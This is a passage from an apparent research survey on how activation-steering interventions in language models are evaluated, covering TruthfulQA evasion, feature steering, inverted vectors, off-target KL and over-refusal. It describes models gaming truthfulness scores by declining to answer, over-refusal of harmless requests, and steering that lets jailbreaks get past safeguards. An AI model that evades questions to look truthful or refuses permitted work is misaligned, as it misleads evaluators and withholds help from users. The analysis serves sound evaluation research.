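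Raedler and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning makes the activation space more anisotropic, meaning that activations bunch along a few directions instead of spreading evenly. Unrelated behaviours would then have similar directions. Adding a vector of length 1 moves the activation along another behaviour's direction by the cosine similarity between the two, so if the similarity rises from 0.1 to 0.6, this side effect becomes six times as large.

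One hypothesis is that fine-tuning makes behaviours share internal representations, so that steering one alters others. *A Low-Rank Subspace Analysis of LLM Interventions* offers some support, since it finds that refusal, sycophancy and other behaviours share representations, and that editing one alters the others. However, it studies instruction-tuned models, so it can't show that fine-tuning causes the overlap. A simpler possibility is that a fine-tuned model produces few stereotypes to begin with. If their probability is only 0.02, steering can't lower it by more than 0.02, so any larger change must involve other output. Comparing the same model before and after fine-tuning, with the probability of each category reported separately, would help distinguish the two explanations.

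### Truth and informativeness

A model can also score well on a test of truthfulness by declining to answer. Lin, Hilton and Evans (2021), in *TruthfulQA*, wrote 817 questions that invite common misconceptions, such as whether coughing can stop a heart attack. They count an answer as truthful if it avoids asserting anything false, so a model that answered "No comment" to every question would get a perfect score for truthfulness. They therefore also score whether an answer is informative, meaning that it reduces the uncertainty the question raised. The rater instructions in *Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes* (2022) likewise treat an entirely off-topic answer as uninformative.

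The best model, a version of GPT-3 with a prompt that encouraged careful answers, was truthful on 58% of questions but both truthful and informative on only 21%. The human participant scored 94% and 87%. Changing GPT-3's prompt significantly affected truthfulness but not the percentage of answers that were both truthful and informative, so the prompts mostly changed how often the model avoided the question.

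Li, Patel and colleagues (2023), in *Inference-Time Intervention*, reported both scores for a method that steers attention heads, the parts of each layer that bring in information from other tokens. They trained a linear probe on each head to separate true answers from false ones, selected the heads with the most accurate probes, and added a vector to each selected head's output. For their main results, this vector was the difference between the mean activations for true and false answers. Fine-tuned versions of GPT-3 judged the steered model's replies for truth and informativeness, and the combined score multiplies the two.

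| Model | Truth (%) | Truth × informativeness (%) | KL divergence after steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-7B | 31.6 → 49.1 | 30.5 → 43.5 | 0.40 |
| Alpaca | 32.7 → 66.6 | 32.5 → 65.1 | 0.61 |
| Vicuna | 55.6 → 88.6 | 51.5 → 74.0 | 1.41 |

(LLaMA-7B had less data for building the vectors than the other two, which are instruction-tuned versions of it, so the rows don't show which model steers best.)

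Alpaca gained almost as much on the combined score as on truth alone, so evasion explains very little of its gain. Vicuna's truth score rose by 33.0 points and its combined score by 22.5, so about a third of the apparent gain disappears when uninformative answers get no credit. Vicuna also had the highest KL divergence.

Methods can rank differently on the combined score than on truth alone. Li and colleagues tried editing individual entries of the activations across all heads, instead of whole heads. On LLaMA-7B, this scored 55.3% on truth, against 45.1% for their usual method. But its combined score was lower, at 39.2% against 42.3%, and it disrupted the model more, with a KL divergence of 1.95 against 0.27.

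Li and colleagues counted how often the model replied "I have no comment" at different steering strengths, and found a trade-off between truthfulness and helpfulness. The combined score rose and then fell as strength increased. Steering along a random direction raised LLaMA-7B's truth score by only 0.7 points, so disturbing the activations does not by itself explain the gains.

TruthfulQA also has a multiple-choice track, in which the model ranks reference answers instead of writing its own. This gives it less opportunity to evade, although "I have no comment" is the reference answer to some questions. In the LLaMA-7B experiment shown above, multiple-choice accuracy rose only from 25.7% to 25.9%, while the combined score for written answers rose by 13 points. Alpaca and Vicuna improved by 4.1 and 5.6 points on multiple choice. Scores for written answers can therefore rise without the model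 getting better at ranking true answers over false ones. The gap doesn't prove that the written gains were false, because the two tracks test different abilities.

The combined score also has a weakness, similar to the label biases described earlier. Under the rater instructions, a bare "No." counts as both truthful and informative when it is correct. Because TruthfulQA targets misconceptions, "no" will often be the right answer to its yes-or-no questions. A vector that merely made the model contradict every premise could therefore earn credit on both scores. Testing the model on ordinary factual questions whose answer is "yes" would reveal this problem.

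### Measuring promotion and suppression separately

Truth and informativeness apply to questions with factual answers. Pres, Ruis and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Reliable Evaluation of Behavior Steering Interventions in LLMs*, proposed a more general protocol. They argued that an evaluation should meet four requirements:

- It should use open-ended text, because that is how people will use the steered model.
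- It should account for the probabilities behind the model's words, as well as the words themselves.
- It should allow comparisons between different behaviours.
- It should compare the steered model with a baseline, such as the same model without steering.

A difference-of-means vector meant to make Llama 2 7B Chat accept changes to its programming illustrates the first requirement. The steered model agreed to speak more formally when asked to choose between "(A) Yes" and "(B) No", but when asked the same question without the options, it replied that it couldn't change its tone without authorisation.

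For the second requirement, they steered the model towards short-sightedness and asked whether it wanted a new car now or a better one in a year. Its reply began "As a farsighted individual, I would prefer the latter", which suggests that the vector failed. The probabilities for the word after "the" give a different picture. Grouped by meaning, the ten most likely words were:

| Next word | Unsteered probability | Steered probability |
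|---|---|---|
| Far-sighted, such as "latter" or "wait" | 0.55 | 0.39 |
| Short-sighted, such as "immediate" or "shorter" | near 0 | 0.56 |
| "Option", which commits to neither | 0.39 | 0.03 |

The vector made short-sighted words more likely, but most of the probability they gained came from "option" and less from the far-sighted words. The probability of "Latter" itself rose from 0.31 to 0.39. This is a single prompt, but it shows that suppressing one answer and promoting its opposite can be largely separate effects.

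For each of 50 prompts per behaviour, GPT-4 wrote one continuation that matches the target behaviour and one that opposes it. The team computed how likely the model considered each continuation, with and without steering, and averaged the changes separately for the two groups. They focused on the quarter of each group where the unsteered model showed the target behaviour least, which means the least likely matching continuations and the most likely opposing ones. The table gives the changes in rescaled log-likelihood for these quarters. In both columns, a positive number is a change in the intended direction.

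| Intervention | Rise in matching text | Fall in opposing text |
|---|---|---|
| Inference-Time Intervention, for truthfulness | 0.08 | 0.08 |
| Difference of means, away from hallucination | 0.03 | 0.04 |
| Difference of means, towards accepting correction | −0.01 | 0.04 |
| Difference of means, towards short-sightedness | −0.02 | 0.05 |

The short-sightedness vector ranks second if judged only by how far it suppressed opposing text. But it also made short-sighted text less likely, so it partly suppressed both kinds. The truthfulness result for Inference-Time Intervention is more convincing, because the likelihood of true continuations rose as much as that of false ones fell. Pres and colleagues conclude that some interventions work less well than earlier papers had reported.

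With 50 prompts, differences of 0.01 or 0.02 may be noise. The steered and unsteered likelihoods were also rescaled separately, with the most likely opposing continuation and the least likely matching one as reference points. A fall shared by every continuation can therefore not show up in the score, and a change in a reference continuation can shift all the other values. Reporting the unscaled likelihoods too would show whether the short-sightedness vector made both kinds of text less likely.

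Pres and colleagues acknowledge that GPT-4's continuations may be unlike anything Llama would write, and that their method doesn't capture the full distribution over next tokens. The second limitation matters most when the goal is to reduce a behaviour. If steering makes the model refuse or change the subject more often, the protocol has no continuations that would show the increase. Adding a third group of continuations, containing refusals and irrelevant replies, would let the protocol measure it.

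### Anthropic's tests of social-bias features

Anthropic's *Evaluating feature steering* (2024), a larger study from the same month, systematically tested 29 sparse-autoencoder features in Claude 3 Sonnet rather than presenting selected demonstrations. Most of the features related to social bias or political views. The team varied the steering strength from −20 to 20 and measured accuracy on MMLU and on PubMedQA, a set of medical research questions. Accuracy held up between −5 and 5 and fell sharply beyond that range. The team was surprised that the same limits applied to all 29 features.

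Durmus and colleagues (2024), in the *Appendix to "Evaluating Feature Steering"*, give an example of steering outside the range. They asked the model to complete "I asked the nurse a question, and", and strengthened a feature labelled "gender bias awareness". Without steering, the model offered six completions, five calling the nurse "she" or "her" and one calling the nurse "he". At a strength of 5, it gave one completion with "she" and added a comment about gender in nursing. At 12, it wrote about the shortage of men in elementary teaching and never completed the sentence. A count of completions that refer to the nurse as female would fall from five to one to zero, but it would reach zero only because the model had stopped doing the task.

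Even within the usable range, the effects of steering were not predictable. Raising the strength of the gender-bias feature from −5 to 5 increased the gender bias score on BBQ by 10% and the age bias score by 13%. A feature for opposition to abortion increased anti-immigration answers by 21.6%, while a feature about immigrants taking jobs changed them by only 3.9%. Anthropic points out that its feature labels describe the text in which a feature is active, which may not match the effect of strengthening it.

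Prompting can also cause such cross-topic changes. When Durmus and colleagues told the model to support immigration strongly, it chose the anti-abortion answer 38.7% of the time, compared with 51.0% when they told it to oppose immigration strongly. A fair test of a steering vector's side effects therefore compares them with those of a prompt that has the same aim.

Strengthening either of the two most promising features, neutrality and multiple perspectives, tended to reduce bias scores in all nine BBQ categories. The neutrality feature also slightly reduced accuracy on BBQ, but the multiple-perspectives feature did not. Some BBQ questions leave out the information needed to answer, so "can't be determined" is correct, while others state the answer in the text. A model that became more reluctant to choose anyone would look less biased but would get more of the second kind wrong. This may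 explain the neutrality feature's loss of accuracy, and reporting results separately for the two kinds of question would test it.

The study covered 29 features out of millions and relied mainly on multiple-choice tests, with ten sampled answers per question. Its results are evidence that off-target changes occur in a large commercial model, but they provide little basis for estimating how common those changes are.

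### When silence or neutrality is the goal

Designers may want a model that says less. For example, someone building a system that answers questions about drug doses may prefer "I don't know" to a confident guess. Li and colleagues accept this and advise users who are very worried about false answers to increase the steering strength. Pres and colleagues likewise note that, for toxicity, reducing the unwanted text matters more than promoting an alternative.

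Whether uninformative answers count as gaming depends on the claim. If a researcher claims that steering made Vicuna state fewer falsehoods, the relevant result is the rise in truth to 88.6%, and uninformative answers legitimately contribute to it. If the claim is that Vicuna gives people more true information, the relevant score is 74.0%. A paper should still report the drawbacks of caution. In *Context-Grounding Gains Are Mediated by Pre-existing Machinery* (2026), for example, suppression came with a higher share of indecisive answers, 41% compared with 27%. When the aim is to reduce excessive refusals, as in *Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?* (2026), refusing a harmless request is itself a failure.

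As Anthropic strengthened a feature for political neutrality, the share of anti-abortion answers rose from 32% to 50%. Whether the steering succeeded depends on whether it was meant to balance the two positions evenly or to reduce anti-abortion answers.

"Less bias" is also unclear, because papers define bias differently. *DSO*, a paper from Apple, treats bias correction as requiring equal probabilities of an outcome across demographic groups. *Unsupervised Concept Vector Extraction for Bias Control in LLMs* (2025) defines gender bias as a difference in predictions that comes from how the model represents femininity and masculinity, and notes that this difference may or may not be harmful. The choice of benchmark can also change the result. In *Shifting Perspectives*, Siddique, Khalid and colleagues tuned steering vectors on BBQ and reported average improvements of 12.8% on BBQ, 8.3% on another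 bias test and 1% on StereoSet. The smaller gains on the other two tests may come from tuning on BBQ, from differences in what the tests measure, or from both.

Researchers who choose the definition of success after seeing the results can pick whichever one makes the vector look best. Pres and colleagues recommend stating explicitly what output counts as successful steering. In the invented example, suppose the researcher had declared beforehand that stereotyped output must fall and unrelated output must not rise. Vector A would pass, but vector B would fail because it produces more stereotypes, and vector C would fail because it makes the model go off topic.

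## Internal readouts that move without the model's computation following

Researchers sometimes judge steering by a measurement inside the model, such as a probe's output or the activation's projection on the steering vector. This avoids relying on an LLM judge. But the measurement can rise without any change in what the model computes afterward, and in the simplest case it is certain to rise.

### Projection onto the added vector

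As the politeness example showed, projection onto the added vector at the edited layer rises whatever the prompt. Written as a dot product, the readout becomes

v·(h + αv) = v·h + α‖v‖²

With v = (2, 1), each unit of steering strength α adds 5 to the readout. The two blunt prompts start with readouts of 3 and 9, and the polite prompts average 11. At α = 2, the blunt prompts' readouts rise to 13 and 19, both above the polite average. Deleting every later layer would not change these readouts.

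Measuring along a separately derived direction *w* at the same layer solves only part of the problem. The readout rises by α(w·v), which the researcher can calculate without running the model. It can show what the vector contains, such as whether it overlaps with a direction for sentence length, but not how the model uses the vector.

Later layers are more informative, but the residual stream carries the added vector forward to them. If Δ is the change in what the intervening layers write to the stream, a later readout along *v* rises by

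α‖v‖² + v·Δ

Only v·Δ depends on the model's response. In the example at α = 1, a rise of 5 at the later layer means the intervening layers contributed nothing along *v*. A rise of 9 means they added 4, and a rise of 1 means they cancelled most of the vector. A later readout is better evidence if the researcher builds its direction from activations at that layer, subtracts the part that the stream carried there, and finds a larger rise than random vectors of the same length produce. Reading the output of a later attention head makes the subtraction unnecessary, because a head writes new output instead of passing the stream along. Even then, the readout shows only that later parts of the model respond, so the researcher still has to check the text.

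Some steering methods set the readout directly. In *A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition*, Aparin and Gaintseva (2026) define an activation's concept score as its cosine similarity with the steering vector. Three of the six methods they compare adjust the edit for each token so that this score reaches a chosen target, such as 0.7. Reaching the target therefore can't count as a result for these methods.

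Two edits with the same concept score can have different effects on the rest of the activation. Suppose an activation starts perpendicular to the concept vector. An edit that rotates it to a cosine of 0.7 while keeping its length shrinks everything else to √(1 − 0.7²), or 71%, of its original size. An edit that reaches the same cosine by adding the vector leaves everything else intact but makes the activation 40% longer.

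Aparin and Gaintseva tested both kinds of edit on seven models with 1 to 70 billion parameters, steering truthfulness, sentiment and toxicity. At high concept scores, the length-preserving edit raised perplexity much more than the other edit and reduced MMLU accuracy more. They then held the score at 0.7 and varied only the length. Making the activation 20% longer than the original reduced perplexity by a factor of about 1.8, while the behavioural scores stayed within about 2.5 percentage points of each other. The concept score was therefore a reasonable guide to behaviour in this comparison, but it did not reflect the difference in fluency. They steered one layer per model, so the best length may differ elsewhere.

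### Vectors that signal presence but suppress the concept

A vector can detect a concept accurately and still steer the model away from that concept when added to its activations. Torop, Masoomi and Dy (2026), in *Inverted Detection and Control in Steering Vectors*, found such vectors in the outputs of individual attention heads. They call a vector inverted if activations from text with the concept project further along it than activations from other text, yet adding it makes the model express the concept less. Subtracting it makes the model express the concept more.

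They tested Gemma 3 12B, Qwen 2.5 14B and Olmo 3 7B on corrigibility (here, willingness to accept changes that make the model less helpful, harmless or honest), wealth-seeking, short-sightedness, refusal and truthfulness. For each model and concept, they built a difference-of-means vector for every head and kept the vectors that detected the concept with an AUROC of at least 0.85, or 0.80 for truthfulness. They then steered each of these heads separately at more than 40 strengths and measured the concept on multiple-choice questions. One wealth-seeking vector in Qwen had an AUROC of 0.97, but the model's wealth-seeking score fell with each increase in steering strength.

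The study doesn't establish how common inverted vectors are. Torop and colleagues found them in all 15 pairs, but they selected the three with the largest effect in each pair, so the total of 45 doesn't indicate what share of heads have one. These reversals also differ from those that Tan and colleagues found on individual questions, because an inverted vector has the wrong effect on average across the whole set of questions.

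Torop and colleagues steered one head and recorded how far the outputs of later heads moved along those heads' own concept vectors. They divided each movement by the standard deviation of the later head's usual readings. If a head's readings normally have a standard deviation of 2 and steering lowers them by 1, the response is −0.5. For each later head that detects the concept well, they fitted a line to the responses at different steering strengths, and then they averaged the slopes.

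This average was usually positive for ordinary vectors and negative for inverted ones. An inverted vector therefore makes the concept look present in the head where the researcher adds the vector, but absent in later heads. The sign of the average alone correctly classified 81% of 90 vectors, half of them inverted. The team measured the later heads at the last token of the question, before the model had written anything, so the steered text can't have caused the pattern. They consider the pattern a useful diagnostic but don't claim that it explains the reversal.

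The test also offers a way to improve steering. Li and colleagues' Inference-Time Intervention steers all of its selected heads with the same sign, so any head whose vector is inverted counteracts the others. Torop and colleagues reversed the sign for each head whose average was negative and compared this version with the original on free-text answers. For each version, they used the number of heads and the steering strength that had worked best on separate validation questions.

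Correcting the signs improved the results of 27 of 30 experiments, by 0.9% to 138%. The experiments cover raising and lowering each concept in each model, and all three failures were in Qwen. The truthfulness results in Gemma show the problem that the correction addresses.

| Share of answers judged truthful | Aim: more truthful | Aim: less truthful |
|---|---|---|
| No steering | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| Same sign for all heads | 0.71 | 0.75 |
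| Signs corrected | 0.82 | 0.65 |

Without the correction, steering towards truthfulness had no effect, and steering away from it made the answers slightly more truthful. With 412 test questions, a change from 0.71 to 0.75 could be due to chance, but a change from 0.71 to 0.82 is unlikely to be. The best strength found in the search was only 0.25 for uncorrected steering towards truthfulness, compared with 8 for the corrected version, which suggests that stronger steering without the correction did not help.

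The free-text results are better evidence than the multiple-choice results, because at some strengths up to 80% of the multiple-choice answers were the same option. A further control would be to reverse the same number of randomly chosen heads. If that also helped, part of the gain would come from weakening the original edit.

### Transplanting the model's own activation

*When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* uses a transplant to test whether effective steering recreates the activation the model produces when it performs the task normally.

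The prompts contain ten worked examples of a task followed by a new question. A correct prompt for translation into Spanish pairs "dog" with "perro" and "cat" with "gato". A shuffled prompt pairs the same words incorrectly, so the examples no longer demonstrate translation. The team ran a shuffled prompt and tried to restore the right answer by editing the activation at the prompt's last token.

One edit replaced this activation, at a single layer, with the activation from the matching correct prompt. Another added a function vector, a steering vector made from the average output of a few attention heads that matter for the task. The team measured how much each edit increased the log-probability of the right answer relative to a wrong one. They divided this increase by the gain from transplanting the correct-prompt activation at that layer and every later one, so a score of 1 means the edit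 matched the gain from the repeated transplant. The repeated transplant made each model choose the right answer on all 64 test prompts.

| Edit at one layer | Qwen2.5-7B, past tense | Llama-3.1-8B, Spanish |
|---|---|---|
| Correct-prompt activation | 0.014 | −0.015 |
| Steering vector | 0.544 | 0.824 |
| Steering vector, reduced to natural size | 0.007 | 0.017 |
| Natural change, enlarged to the vector's size | 0.612 | −0.101 |
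| Another task's vector, same size | 0.665 | −0.028 |
| Random vector, same size | 0.175 | −0.316 |

The transplant had almost no effect, although it used the model's own activation for the task. The steering vector worked, but it was 77 times as long as the typical difference between correct and shuffled activations in Qwen, and 26 times as long in Llama. It stopped working when the team scaled it down to the length of that difference.

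The vector's direction mattered in Llama, where no other large vector had nearly as strong an effect. In Qwen, a vector for a different task did slightly better than the past-tense vector. A researcher who tested only the past-tense vector in Qwen could easily have concluded that its effect was specific to the past-tense task.

These results show that steering can work without reproducing the model's normal activation at the edited layer, but the vector may still rely on part of the model's normal mechanism. The transplant changed only the last token, while the earlier tokens still came from the shuffled prompt. The model may also represent the task at other positions, across several layers, or later in the network.

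The transplant may have failed at these layers because the correct-prompt activation did not yet contain the task information. The team added the vectors at layer 7 in Qwen and layer 8 in Llama, but built them from the outputs of attention heads in later layers, which would not yet have run at that point in a normal pass. Transplanting the activation just after those heads would be a fairer test. The study also covers only one task and one layer per model, chosen because steering worked well there.

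In one further experiment, the team added the vector at the usual layer and subtracted it at a later one. The task-specific effect disappeared unless they waited until roughly layers 18 to 25 to subtract it, so the model had not quickly converted the vector into a lasting task representation of its own. In another, they told the model to answer with arbitrary labels and then swapped the labels' meanings. If the vector supported the correct answer, its effect should have moved to the other label, but it did not, and part of it stayed with the same literal label. This resembles the label preferences in two-answer tests, although the vector acts through many later layers and need not be a constant bias on the logits.

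The same study describes an edit that the model does use as expected. The team fine-tuned a seven-billion-parameter Qwen model to track a state through a series of moves and write down the state after each one. They then changed part of one state in the activations while leaving the written text alone. If the model uses the edited state, it should apply the next move to that state.

An arithmetic example shows why this test is demanding. Suppose a model has reached 5 in a calculation, and an edit changes its internal value to 7. The model should then write 10 if the next instruction is "add 3" and 14 if it is "double". An edit that only makes the model more likely to write "10" would fail on the second instruction.

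In the experiment, the model continued from the edited state in 80% of test cases for one set of rules and 91% for another, compared with about 2% for random edits. Changing the next move changed the result as the rules required. With the same edit, the original model and one that the team had trained to write only the final state performed at chance. Yet a probe could read the edited part of the state perfectly in all three models. This isn't surprising, since the prompt contained the state as a written token, but it shows that a probe can read information perfectly from a model that doesn't use it.

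Function vectors also did fairly well on this task, producing the desired next state on 64.3% of new examples. But at most 13.4% of their squared length lay in the 16-dimensional space that the successful state edit used. Judged only by correct next states, the two edits would have seemed to work in much the same way.

### Measuring distribution shift

The factors of 77 and 26 are one measure of distribution shift, given by the length of the edit divided by the length of a natural change. Dividing by the natural change accounts for differences in activation scale between models. Qwen's vector had a length of 210.8 and Llama's 20.2, so Qwen's edit was about ten times longer in absolute terms but only about three times longer relative to the natural changes. Where no matching pair of prompts exists, researchers can divide by the typical length of the activation instead.

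A second measure is the share of activations that fall outside their usual range. A researcher records a readout on ordinary text, finds the interval that contains the middle 99% of values, and counts how many steered activations fall outside it. Without steering, the share is 1%. If the readout follows a normal distribution, an edit that raises it by two standard deviations puts 28% of activations outside the range, and one that raises it by four puts 92% outside.

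This measure can miss unusual combinations of values. In the politeness example, the four prompts gave (3, 2), (5, 4), (1, 1) and (3, 3), so the two entries never differed by more than 1. The activation (5, 1) is within the observed range on each entry, but its entries differ by 4. The Mahalanobis distance would detect this because it accounts for how the entries normally vary together. Estimating it reliably takes a lot of data when activations have thousands of entries.

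Both measures describe the activation itself, whereas KL divergence measures how much the output probabilities change. Successful steering has to change some of these probabilities, so it helps to separate the intended change from the rest. *FishBack* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) does this with off-target KL, which is computed by removing the tokens that express the concept, rescaling the remaining probabilities to add up to 1, and taking the divergence between the unsteered and steered distributions.

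Suppose the concept is the third-person verb form, and the next token can be "run", "runs", "the" or "a".

| | "run" | "runs" | "the" | "a" | Off-target KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.20 | – |
| Edit A | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0 |
| Edit B | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.38 |

Both edits make "runs" four times as likely as "run". Edit A doesn't change the relative probabilities of "the" and "a", but edit B reverses them.

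### Comparing disturbance at the same concept change

Comparing off-target KL between methods is misleading if one method steers less. For small edits, the divergence grows with the square of the edit's length, so halving the edit cuts the divergence to about a quarter. A method could therefore appear four times as clean by moving the concept half as far, and a vector of zeros would have no off-target divergence at all.

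Wang and colleagues avoid this by holding the concept change fixed. They define the concept probability as the desired verb form's share of the total probability of both forms, and adjust each method until this probability reaches 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 or 0.9. They compare two methods only on prompts where both reached the same target.

Their own method, FishBack, looks for the edit that reaches the target with the least change to the output. For a small edit δ at some layer,

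KL ≈ ½ δᵀGδ

where the matrix *G* records how strongly each direction at that layer affects the output probabilities. If *q* is the direction in which the concept score rises fastest, the edit must satisfy q·δ = ρ, where ρ is the desired change. The best edit is then proportional to G⁻¹q, which favours directions that change the concept but have little effect on the output as a whole.

In a two-dimensional example, *q* is (1, 1), the desired change is 1, and the output is four times as sensitive to the first entry as to the second, so that KL ≈ ½(4δ₁² + δ₂²). Moving straight along *q* gives δ = (0.5, 0.5) and a divergence of 0.625. The best edit, (0.2, 0.8), has a lower divergence of 0.40 but is longer (0.82 compared with 0.71). Ranking the two by size would therefore favour the straight edit, even though it disturbs the output more.

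The team tested the method on third-person, progressive and past-tense verb forms. The table shows the median ratio of each comparison method's off-target KL to FishBack's. A value above 1 means FishBack disturbed other predictions less.

| Comparison method | GPT-2 Small | Llama-3-8B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difference of means | 1.42 | 2.22 | 1.77 |
| Inference-Time Intervention | 2.01 | 3.08 | 3.61 |
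| Same procedure as FishBack, but without *G* | 1.30 | 1.79 | 2.45 |
| Best of five existing methods on each prompt | 1.25 | 1.64 | 1.49 |

Across the five existing methods, the median ratios ranged from 1.4 to 6.5 on GPT-2 Small, and from 1.8 to 3.6 on the early and middle layers of the two larger models. The third row suggests that part of the gain comes from *G* itself, but the advantage over the version without *G* was not statistically significant at the deepest layers tested in the larger models.

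Individual cases vary a lot around these medians. On GPT-2 Small, the difference-of-means vector caused less off-target change than FishBack in about three cases out of ten. The matching rule also excludes prompts on which either method missed a target, so a method that failed on the hardest prompts would be compared only on easier ones. Readers therefore also need to consider how often each method reached its targets, which Wang and colleagues report separately.

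Verb forms suit this test because researchers can list the tokens that express them. They can't do this for honesty or cruelty, so they have no obvious way to divide the vocabulary into target and off-target tokens. Off-target KL also covers only the next token, whereas a steered reply can drift further from the original with every token.

Fixing the concept change requires fixing a target score, which can itself be gamed. A constant bias that raises the logits of all third-person forms could reach any target Wang and colleagues set. It would leave the relative probabilities of all other tokens unchanged, so its off-target KL at that token would be exactly zero. But it would promote "runs" after "they" as readily as after "she". A low off-target KL therefore shows that the edit moved the score efficiently, but a separate test is needed to show whether it promotes these forms only where they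 are grammatical.

### Whether unusual activations matter

People who use steering in practice may object that they only need the right output, whether or not the activations look natural. The transplant results partly support them, because the natural activation failed at the tested layer and the unnaturally large vector worked. If the claim is only that a vector makes Llama translate words in a particular prompt format, a test in that format is enough.

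In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence*, Herbster, Zborowski and colleagues (2026) used steering to restore honesty in models whose system prompts told them to deceive. One of their methods checks each token's projection on the honesty vector and, if it is too low, moves it to a value typical of honest replies. The projection reaches its target by construction, so they judged the method by its effect on the text. An LLM judge rated honesty and coherence separately. They also measured how close the replies were in meaning to those from a model prompted to be honest, and the probability the unsteered model assigned to the text.

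Their results also show why a brief behavioural test can miss the effects of an unusual edit. On single replies from Llama-3.3-70B, all three steering methods substantially raised honesty, with coherence scores of about 87 to 89 out of 100. But adding the same vector to every token reduced general abilities more than editing only tokens with low projections, as the other two methods did, and it made the model repeat itself much more in long conversations. The selective methods differ from the uniform one both in which tokens they edit and in how far they move them, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of unusual activations.

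The label-swapping experiment is more direct evidence against the objection. The function vectors gave the right behaviour in the original format, but their effect did not follow the correct answer when the labels changed meaning. The state edit kept giving the right result when the next move changed. How an edit works therefore matters whenever a researcher expects it to hold in situations the tests did not cover.

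A small shift also does not guarantee that the intended concept moved. At natural size, the function vectors barely disturbed the model but produced less than 2% of the reference gain. An inverted vector can keep the text coherent and raise the projection at the edited head while making the concept less common in the output. The response of later heads can reveal this before the model writes anything, but the sign of that response misclassified 19% of the vectors that Torop and colleagues classified. Testing behaviour with the vector added and then subtracted checks the sign directly.

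## Collateral effects the target score does not show

Steering can succeed in changing the intended concept and still damage other behavior. It becomes metric gaming when the damage itself produces the score. Suppose a model refuses 40 of 100 harmless requests that merely sound dangerous, and 95 of 100 harmful ones. A researcher who wants the model to refuse fewer of the harmless requests tries three steering vectors.

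| | Harmless requests refused | Harmful requests refused | What the vector does |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 40 | 95 | – |
| Vector A | 10 | 95 | Helps the model tell the two kinds apart |
| Vector B | 10 | 60 | Makes the model refuse less of everything |
| Vector C | 10 | 10 | Makes the model write gibberish, which contains no refusals |

If the target score is the share of harmless requests that the model does not refuse, all three vectors get 90%, and only the other measurements distinguish them. Vector C's score is clearly gaming. Whether vector B's score is gaming depends on what the researcher claims. Vector B does make the model refuse fewer harmless requests, although it also seriously reduces safety. But if the researcher claims that the model now distinguishes harmless from harmful requests better, the score is gaming, because the vector made the model less likely to refuse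 requests in general.

### Three kinds of specificity

*Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?* examines this problem, known as over-refusal, in four instruction-tuned models with two to eight billion parameters. An edit is specific if it changes only the intended property, and the researchers divide specificity into three kinds:

- **General specificity:** the model keeps its fluency and its unrelated abilities, such as mathematics.
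- **Control specificity:** closely related behaviour stays as it was. A model steered to refuse fewer harmless requests should still refuse harmful ones.
- **Robust specificity:** the related behaviour also survives prompt shift, such as jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a model's safeguards.

Of the 12 earlier steering papers and benchmarks the researchers reviewed, eight tested general specificity and two tested control specificity, one of them only in part. None tested robust specificity.

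The researchers compared five steering methods. The table gives the results for difference-of-means vectors. The first column is the share of harmless but dangerous-sounding requests that the model did not refuse. The other two columns are safety scores from Llama Guard 2, a model trained to detect harmful content.

| Model | Harmless requests not refused (%) | Safety on harmful requests (%) | Safety on harmful requests with a jailbreak (%) |
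|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 84 → 92 | 97 → 93 | 55 → 27 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 84 → 94 | 88 → 86 | 60 → 44 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 68 → 100 | 95 → 87 | 92 → 77 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 63 → 81 | 92 → 96 | 60 → 44 |

A paper that reported the first two columns, along with fluency and general knowledge, would describe most of these edits as safe. Across all five methods, safety on ordinary harmful requests fell significantly in only four of the 20 combinations of model and method. With jailbreaks it fell in all 20, by between 5 and 30 percentage points. (The paper's figure of a 35–55% drop for Llama-3.1-8B is relative to the unsteered score of 55%. In absolute terms the drop is 19 to 30 points.)

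How the researchers chose the steering strength helps explain why the ordinary check looked so good. Using validation prompts that included no jailbreaks, they picked the strength with the largest gap between compliance with harmless-sounding requests and compliance with harmful ones. This rule discards settings that badly damage ordinary safety, so the later check on similar harmful requests tests something the tuning had already protected.

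A shift in the model's threshold for refusing could produce the results in all three columns. Suppose refusal leads compliance by 1 on a harmless request that sounds dangerous, by 6 on an openly harmful request, and by 2 on the same harmful request inside a jailbreak. A vector that lowers every lead by 3 makes the model answer the harmless request and the jailbreak but still refuse the openly harmful request. The researchers' explanation is similar. In Qwen, the activations for harmful requests with jailbreaks were close to those for harmless requests, so a vector that encourages compliance with one also encourages compliance with the other.

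If this explanation is right, these vectors resemble vector B more than vector A, but would look like vector A in tests that used only openly harmful requests. A useful comparison would be a logit bias against the usual opening words of a refusal, set to give the same level of compliance. If the bias weakened safety by the same amount, the vector would be doing little more than moving the threshold.

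The researchers also tried to protect refusal directly by adding harmful requests with refusals to the examples that the vector should favour. For most methods, safety under jailbreaks fell about as much with these examples as without them. Another method builds one vector for false refusals and one for justified refusals, then removes their shared part from the first. With this method, safety under jailbreaks fell by between 9 and 25 points. Llama-3.2-3B had the largest rise in compliance on the test in the table but lost less safety under jailbreaks than Llama-3.1-8B, so the loss does not simply follow the rise in compliance.

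A directly optimised vector in Qwen comes close to vector C. It raised the compliance score by 4 points, while accuracy on MMLU fell from 62% to 33% and perplexity on ordinary requests rose from about 4 to 16. The score counts any reply without a refusal phrase as compliance, so broken text also counts. In this case, the usual checks of general ability were enough to detect the damage.

### Following a passage or copying from it

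The same study includes a case that may be gaming in the strict sense. The aim was to make a model follow a passage in its prompt when the passage contradicts what the model learned in training. The related ability is answering from memory when there is no passage. The prompt shift adds an irrelevant passage, such as one that names the 1996 winner of a basketball championship when the question is who won in 1994.

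The table shows the percentage of right answers with difference-of-means vectors. With a contradicting passage, the right answer is the one in the passage, and in the other two columns it is the original answer.

| Model | Contradicting passage | No passage | Irrelevant passage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 35 → 52 | 49 → 48 | 46 → 25 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 55 → 80 | 42 → 40 | 25 → 4 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 52 → 62 | 32 → 27 | 22 → 4 |
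| Gemma-2-2B | 55 → 69 | 18 → 20 | 14 → 1 |

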